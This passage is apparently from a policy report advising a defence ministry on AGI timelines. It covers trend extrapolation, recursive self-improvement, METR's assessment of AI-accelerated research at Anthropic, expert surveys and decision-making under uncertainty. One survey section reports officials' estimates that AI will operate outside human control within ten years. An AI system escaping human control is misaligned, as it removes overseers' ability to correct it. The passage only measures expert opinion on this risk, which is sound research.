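The same calculation puts OpenAI's 80 percent point at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. This is a rough extrapolation from two ranges of task length, but it supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reliability on real work is growing far more slowly than the famous trend lines suggest. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now give agents harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

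Long horizons are hard to measure even for software. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the others. By May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, which is one reason it needed new tasks. Lee gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Doubling a model's time horizon may not always take the same improvement in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. This affects today's trend less, because the best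 models passed 30 minutes some time ago and difficulty rises almost regularly with task length above that.

### A second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability by fitting both to the known results. A new model therefore does not need a result on every benchmark, and harder benchmarks can replace saturated ones while scores stay comparable over time.

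Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was five points above GPT-6 Astra's score and also above the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, the best score would reach 188 by November 2027. This projection is hard to turn into a forecast of AGI because nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI. Time horizons are easier for officials to picture because they are measured in units of time.

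*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no one has shown that a point on an AI index is the same amount of improvement at every level. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of heating at any temperature. If later points on the index are easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration. Forecasters can still use the index to rank models and notice a break in the trend, but a statement that AI is improving twice as fast always refers to a particular scale.

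Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, a test of machine-learning problems in which models had no external tools, but it had too little early data on that test to be sure. The index and the time horizon are therefore not fully independent evidence, because both have improved fastest in the kinds of work that developers can most easily train for.

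### Forecasting from computing power

Before AI could do much useful work, forecasters had no trend in the tasks it could complete to extend. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed another approach, known as biological anchors. She estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take, and then when a developer could afford it.

Cotra took the first estimate from biology. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a person learns for about a billion seconds by the age of 32, that learning takes about 10^24 operations. At the high end, the brains of all the animals in our evolutionary history performed perhaps 10^41 operations. Cotra placed most of her probability between these two figures, on estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to a brain.

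The second half of the method combines cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient software. If the largest training run uses 10^26 operations and these factors together multiply its effective size by ten each year, a requirement of 10^30 is four years away and one of 10^34 is eight. A ten-thousandfold disagreement about the brain therefore changes the forecast by four years.

Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050 in the original report, and she moved it to about 2040 two years later. Training runs passed 10^24 operations in the early 2020s without producing AGI, so the lifetime figure, to which she had given little weight, was too low if taken literally. Biological anchors are now mostly of historical interest because forecasters can observe what AI models do with a given amount of computation instead of guessing from brains. Sarma and colleagues report that newer forecasting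 models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s.

### When AI helps to build AI

In Cotra's forecast, human researchers set the pace at which software became more efficient. That pace can change if AI does a growing share of the research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a cycle called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company hands coding and experiments to its best model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still.

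Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built this feedback into an economic model in 2023. As effective computing power grows, AI can perform a larger share of cognitive tasks, including research on chips and software. That research further raises effective computing power, and AI's commercial success attracts more investment. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them.

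Whether the cycle speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when researchers double the total effort they have ever put in. Suppose AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is one-half, the second takes 24 months and the third 48, so progress slows even though AI researchers are multiplying. Forecasters who expect a software-only singularity, in which progress keeps accelerating without any new chips, think that r is above 1.

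The formula assumes that research requires only thinking, but testing an idea also requires chips and sometimes a training run of several weeks. Suppose half the time in a project goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding were instant, the project would be only twice as fast.

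A shortage of data can slow research in a similar way, especially for work such as running a port, which agents cannot practise freely. An AI company can buy more chips and build simulators, although both take time.

AI could also loosen these limits by choosing better experiments, a skill AI researchers call research taste. If one experiment is as informative as three used to be, the same supply of chips yields three times as much information. Much of the disagreement about the next few years is over how soon models will have this skill.

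### Evidence from inside the companies

The most detailed evidence on AI research automation comes from a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

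The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result includes unreleased models, which matter because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

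The figure also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

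METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present speed-up, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this view, which changed several times as more information came in.

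Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this was because the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but a government would still have to rely on METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR and is alarmed by the findings, agrees that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

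Anthropic staff who use its best internal model give a much higher figure for their own productivity, about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited research showing that people judge such speed-ups badly. Still, the estimates of 12 for individuals and about two for the company could both be right. If AI made 45 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast.

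In OpenAI's report, agents helped more with some research tasks than with others, and people still played a large role. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas in pre-training for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, with GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said that their own idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Others said that agents still lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking.

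Google DeepMind has reported the least acceleration. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, it found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

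Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models, or using the term loosely for any AI assistance. An interview remark without figures is weaker evidence than a measured index, so Google's October finding should still count against the idea that every leading company has doubled its pace. It does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the two companies measure progress on different scales and may use their models differently. The Google result does show that a company can let AI write most of its code and see little change in how fast its models improve, as one would expect if experiments were the bottleneck.

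*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides more direct evidence on that bottleneck. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The researchers compared it with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

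If the result carries over to full-scale research, scarce chips will slow AI progress less than many sceptics expect. That is uncertain, because someone had already chosen the eight tasks. When METR's researchers asked models to come up with useful evaluations, they got nothing they wanted. Models may already be better than experts at finding efficient ways to reach a given goal, but people are still better at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

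### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its AI Futures Model combines a measured trend with the feedback from automating AI research. The model first estimates the arrival date of an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates how faster coding and better research taste would speed up later AI progress.

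Earlier versions used METR's time horizon to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they wanted an alternative because nobody knows what horizon such a coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A few months earlier, one of them had lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, mainly because a new model impressed him.

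They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast for the automated coder is May 2028.

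One weakness of this method is that the present uplift is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2, with the other inputs unchanged, delays the automated coder's forecast arrival by a year, to May 2029.

The three forecasters also weigh other evidence, and their final forecasts for the automated coder differed widely in August.

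| Forecaster | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three thought the coder could arrive within a year, but their 90th percentiles differ by up to 40 years. They work together and use the same model, so they disagree because they put different numbers into it and trust the result to different degrees.

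METR's report on Anthropic then moved all of them sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. At about that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

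They reached the first forecast in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. When they kept only the full model's runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth had then been slower than in most of those runs.

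The agreement is weaker support than it looks because several of the methods use data from Anthropic, and the group names METR's report as its biggest reason for changing its mind. If that report overestimates the acceleration, most of these dates are too early. The group wrote quickly, warns that its modelling may contain errors, and has not determined why its earlier model was wrong.

They have also missed in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and by August to between 70 and 90 percent. In November they judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had also changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*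 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) recorded in April that it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and it then moved to November 2027.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings but is more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small differences in an accelerating process can shift its outcome by years.

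A superhuman AI researcher could presumably help to build a separate system to work as a supply officer, but that system would still need data about ports, tests against human opponents and permission to act. None of the dates above includes time for that work.

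## Collecting and weighing expert forecasts

The ministry has to rely on people's judgement to estimate how long that work will take and whether the measured trends will last. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting websites collect such judgements. In 2026 their median dates for AGI ranged from about 2032 to 2050, partly because their questions and respondents differed.

### Asking the question

The ministry should ask forecasters about an event that people could later agree had or had not happened, such as an AI system first meeting the ministry's own threshold for supply planning. If it asks when AI will be able to run supply, one officer may think of drafting plans and another of driving the trucks. The question should also state what forecasters should assume, such as whether governments restrict the training of larger models.

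Respondents should first give the chance that the event ever happens, and then their 10th, 50th and 90th percentile years. Someone who sees a 15 percent chance that it never happens has no 90th percentile year, because their cumulative probability reaches only 85 percent.

Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked others about every occupation instead of every task, the even chance moved to 2116.

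The 69-year gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption does not explain it, since both questions asked only what would be feasible. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of harder cases. Also, only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

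The form of the answer also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which the event would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that could do every task, respondents who named years put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. A ministry that asks only for years should therefore expect earlier dates. It could ask half of its experts each way and publish both results.

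### The survey of 111 national security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) is the survey closest to a defence planner's needs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the respondents are a convenience sample, not a random selection of officials.

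Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, diplomats, intelligence leaders and White House staff, along with some academics and technologists. They knew far more about AI than most officials do. More than 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Each was offered $150 to answer more than 70 questions, and 16 answered in an interview.

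The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected AGI by that year, and 80 percent expected it by 2035.

That 80 percent is the share of respondents whose best guess was 2035 or earlier, not the probability of AGI by 2035. It includes people who thought AGI by 2035 was barely more likely than not. The Institute for Security and Technology gives 2040 as the year by which the median respondent was 90 percent sure AGI would arrive, which suggests that a typical respondent was noticeably less than 80 percent sure of AGI by 2035.

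For superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, the median date was 2038. The median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years, although the two median dates are six years apart. These figures can differ because the median respondent on one question need not be the median respondent on another. Twenty respondents said superintelligence would never follow AGI, which does not rule out AGI itself. If the median of 2038 excludes them, the group as a whole expects superintelligence later than that.

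Respondents also gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 percent. Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe before 2050 that kills more than ten million people. Among the 56 people who gave both a risk estimate and the highest risk they would accept, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

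About one in six survey respondents had trouble with the percentile format, even in this well-informed group. Two entered their three years in reverse, which was easy to correct. Another 17 gave years in an order that made no sense, such as a 90th percentile earlier than the 50th. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept only the middle year from each of these 17. The ministry's software should reject impossible answers while the respondent can still correct them.

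### From three years to a probability

Suppose one of the ministry's experts gives 2028, 2032 and 2045 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for when general AI will arrive. The ministry wants to know how likely it is to arrive by 2030 and by 2035, which the expert did not state.

One method is to draw a two-sided normal curve, with half of the probability before 2032, half after, and a separate standard deviation for each side. In a normal curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. The 10th percentile here is 4 years before 2032, so the early side has a standard deviation of 4 / 1.28, or 3.1 years. The 90th percentile is 13 years after 2032, so the late side has a standard deviation of 13 / 1.28, or 10.1 years.

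The year 2030 is two years before the median, or 0.64 of the early spread, which gives a probability of 26 percent. For 2035, three years after the median, the distance is 0.30 of the late spread, which gives 62 percent.

The two halves of this curve meet at different heights, so it has a step at 2032. This shape puts 50 percent of the probability before 2032, as the expert forecast, while a smooth join with the same spreads would put only 24 percent there.

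The curve also places about 3 percent of the probability on dates before 2026, which have already passed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a similar curve to combine their respondents' forecasts and discarded any date before 2026. The table compares the two-sided curve, the same curve without past dates, and straight lines drawn between the expert's three answers.

| Arrival by | Two-sided curve | Without past dates | Straight lines |
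|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 26% | 24% | 30% |
| 2035 | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| 2040 | 78% | 78% | 75% |

The choice of method moves the result by a few percentage points, so the difference between 59% and 62% means little. The choice matters more outside the range the expert gave. For example, the chance of arrival by 2027 depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

The same method gives a rough probability for the national security survey. Someone with a median of 2032 and a 90th percentile of 2040 would give AGI about a 68 percent chance of arriving by 2035.

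### What other groups expect

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was still the most recent large survey of AI researchers when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026. It is now three years old, and opinions were already changing quickly when it was conducted. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from a similar survey in 2022.

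More recent expert opinion comes from a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers on AGI from April and May.

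The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

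The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the experts consider 80 percent likely. Their forecasts therefore imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, not 50 percent. Linear interpolation between the published dates puts the overall probability at 50 percent around 2057.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety answered a similar question before a meeting on existential risk: when could AI fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy? Their median answer was 2033. Those jobs include a good deal of physical work, and one respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

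Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a long-running question on when general AI will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a Turing test in which a skilled questioner tries to expose it, and must also have broad expertise and robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of such a system by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033.

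Leaders at Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. Co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). In November, co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's term refers to an agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, a less demanding standard than Hassabis's.

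| Who was asked | When | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security professionals | April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of 2025 jobs, better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, expertise and robotics | 2033 |
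| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2047, if this century |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
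| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | Before 2028 (65%) |

Definitions explain only part of this spread. The AI safety leaders had to include physical jobs, which the expert panel's definition leaves out, but they still gave a date 17 years earlier. The panel's limit on cost and its higher comparison group make its definition harder to meet in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain a 17-year gap. The two groups also seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve.

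### Whom to ask

AI researchers know the technology, but few of them have practised forecasting. Superforecasters have practised mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and subject experts in one tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. The ministry will want people from both groups, as well as supply officers, who know which parts of their job are harder than they look.

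The ministry could also ask an AI system for a forecast. Metaculus has run regular contests between AI forecasters and its best human ones, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the humans were still ahead in May. Stronger models have come out since then. In any case, a model's forecast of AGI would draw on the published forecasts in its training data, so the ministry should not count it as independent.

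The members of every group in the table selected themselves to some extent. People who think AGI is a century away rarely make a career of AI safety, and an official who doesn't take the subject seriously is unlikely to spend 40 minutes on a survey. Suppose half of all officials expect AGI by 2032, and those officials are three times as likely to respond as the others. Then 75 percent of respondents will expect AGI by 2032.

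Grace and colleagues had a response rate of only 15 percent. To limit the bias this could cause, they gave few hints about the subject in the invitation and paid participants. They also compared the response rates of different groups, and found no bias large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6 percent of their respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which makes a sample of enthusiasts less likely but also means that most of the answers were fairly quick guesses.

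Betting markets select forecasters by their willingness to risk money. This incentive is useful for questions that resolve soon but works badly for distant ones. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and a trader thinks the chance is 60 percent. If the trader could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the contract is worth about 41 cents to them today. Reading that price as a probability would understate the trader's estimate by about 19 percentage points. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies may try to move prices in a market with few traders.

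### Pooling the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of success at the port by 2035 at 90, 80, 70, 20 and 10 percent. The mean is 54 percent and the median is 70 percent. The mean reflects how low the two doubters' forecasts are, while the median would stay at 70 percent even if both said zero.

Published surveys combine individual forecasts in different ways. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which keeps the long tail of people who expect AGI very late. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* took the median of each forecaster's median, which drops most of the information about uncertainty. The two methods could therefore produce different dates from the same answers.

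A large survey can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. The 2023 survey had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 survey only because more people took part. The researchers did not agree with one another any more than before, since the interval describes only how precisely the survey measured average opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute at first misinterpreted the answers to one of its questions. In an early wave, it asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually judge that progress up to 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute read as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats that reading. But a person who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that progress will be moderate. According to the discussion under the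 institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after readers pointed this out.

### The record of past predictions

AGI forecasts cannot yet be scored, but older ones follow a suspicious pattern. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined historical predictions and found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to hold them to it. Sarma and colleagues caution that the finding comes from a limited set of predictions.

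Recent forecasts have shortened the expected wait rather than keeping it constant. Researchers expected machines that could do every task in 45 years when asked in 2016, 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven in early 2026. These forecasters were evidently responding to events, which is better than repeating a habitual number, although they may have overreacted. The Metaculus date moved about 25 years earlier in a single year, to October 2031, and has changed little since 2023. The expert panel's forecast of 2050 is 24 years away, just inside Armstrong and Sotala's range.

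Short-term forecasts can be checked, and they have usually been either about right or too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who forecast AI progress for 2025 were mostly right about benchmarks on AI research. They underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median forecast for when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their good record on benchmarks is a weak reason to take that date seriously, because someone can extend a trend correctly for one year and still be wrong about what it will lead to.

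Experts and superforecasters both underestimated earlier progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel's experts predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. METR measured one of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

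The experts' largest forecasting error so far may be in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In 2025, the most doubtful quarter of the expert panel gave AI a 30 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the most confident quarter gave it 81 percent. AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

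The misses are concentrated in benchmarks and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, whereas the ministry's question is about ports. Forecasters could be underestimating the pace of progress on benchmarks and mathematics while overestimating it for ports, so it would be a mistake to correct for the misses by moving every AGI forecast earlier.

### Interests and shared influences

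Heads of AI companies see unreleased models and internal research, so they know things that most forecasters don't. They also need investors, customers and staff, all of whom are easier to attract if AGI is near. One respondent to the national security survey said companies would "continue to manipulate the definitions of AGI and ASI to create hype for investment". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

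The huge sums these companies spend on computing are weaker evidence for their forecasts than they seem. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the boldest forecasts are often the ones investing the most, so the forecasts and the investments support each other. A company might also invest heavily while doubting that AGI is close, because it could not survive if a rival built it first. Company leaders are well informed but have a stake in their forecasts, so the ministry should ask them for supporting evidence.

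Agreement between groups is also less reassuring if they have all read the same things. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that their respondents' dates were close to those of professional forecasters, which they attribute to a leap in AI ability that all the groups could see. That is probably part of the reason, but nearly all of the respondents follow AI policy, so many will have seen the professionals' forecasts before giving their own. Members of the expert panel influence one another less directly, through the news. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), those with high estimates in one wave often cited the same statement by DeepMind's chief executive.

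The ministry can reduce this problem by collecting its experts' written forecasts and reasons before they meet. If ten experts rely on the same METR chart, the ministry has ten readings of one piece of evidence, and an error in the chart would affect all ten forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can be useful even if it turns out to be false. If a supply officer predicts that fuel will run out on Friday, the ministry can send more so that the fuel lasts.

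Publishing an AGI forecast can make it more or less likely to come true. A widely believed early date may attract money and talent, which would bring AGI closer, or it may lead governments to slow development. A late date may lead investors to put their money elsewhere. To allow for these effects, forecasters have to predict how people will react to their forecasts.

A single unconditional forecast mixes an expert's views on technology with their guesses about politics. Conditional questions help separate the two. The ministry could ask for one set of percentiles assuming that no government restricts training, and another assuming that the United States and China agree on limits from 2028. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions partly because the answers show officials how much a policy might change the date.

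### When the groups disagree

Suppose two engineers inspect the closed port. One thinks only the cranes are damaged and ships can unload in a week. The other thinks the pier has cracked below the waterline and will take 13 weeks to repair. The average is seven weeks, which neither engineer believes. If only the cranes are damaged, a seven-week plan ties up trucks for six weeks longer than necessary. If the pier has cracked, supplies run out six weeks before the port reopens. The officer should keep both estimates and send a diver to check the pier.

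The same applies to AGI. By the rough calculation above, a typical national security respondent gives AGI about a 68 percent chance by 2035. The expert panel gives its version a 20 percent chance by 2039. An average of about 40 percent would hide that one group thinks AGI will probably arrive within ten years and the other thinks it probably won't.

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to look at the beliefs behind AGI forecasts instead of averaging the dates. Forecasters who think scaling is enough to reach AGI expect it in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think new designs are needed give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Some who expect AGI early doubt that the economy will change much before the 2040s. Evidence could support or undermine the claims behind each position.

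The ministry should therefore keep a separate distribution for each group, with its definition of general AI, the date of the survey and the main reasons given. Officials will sometimes need a single number for a budget, and some groups may deserve more weight than others. In that case, officials can state the weights openly and try several sets. If the decision would be the same whether forecasters who expect general AI early got 20 percent of the weight or 80 percent, the ministry can act without settling which group is right.

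## Deciding what to prepare when the date is unknown

The ministry can start preparing before its experts agree on a date for AGI. For each preparation, it needs to know how much risk a delay would add. That depends on the forecasts and on the preparation's lead time, which is the time between deciding on it and having it ready.

### Starting in 2027 or in 2029

Suppose the ministry wants a secure data centre where it can run the strongest AI models on classified supply records, and building one takes four years. It would be ready in 2031 if work starts in 2027, or in 2033 if work starts in 2029. The table uses the two-sided curve from the previous section to show how likely AGI is to arrive before the data centre is ready. The middle row is the expert's forecast from that section.

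| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | AGI comes first if work starts in 2027 | AGI comes first if work starts in 2029 | Risk added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, 2028, 2030 | 97.3% | 99.9% | About 3 points |
| 2028, 2032, 2045 | 37% | 54% | 16 to 17 points |
| 2035, 2047, 2080 | 4.4% | 6.7% | About 2 points |

Waiting adds the most risk under the middle forecast and little under the late or very early ones, because the added risk is the chance that AGI arrives between the two completion dates, 2031 and 2033. Someone who is nearly sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 has little reason to begin a four-year project and should look for preparations that take months.

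Starting early is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the added risk multiplied by the loss that the data centre would prevent. If that loss is $10 billion, starting in 2027 is worth up to about $1.65 billion in extra cost on the middle forecast, but only about $240 million on the late forecast.

The extra cost includes two more years of upkeep and chips that will be two years older when the ministry needs them. The ministry might also build something that, by 2029, it would have known it did not need. If the chance of that is 20 percent and the project costs $1 billion, this risk adds $200 million to the expected cost.

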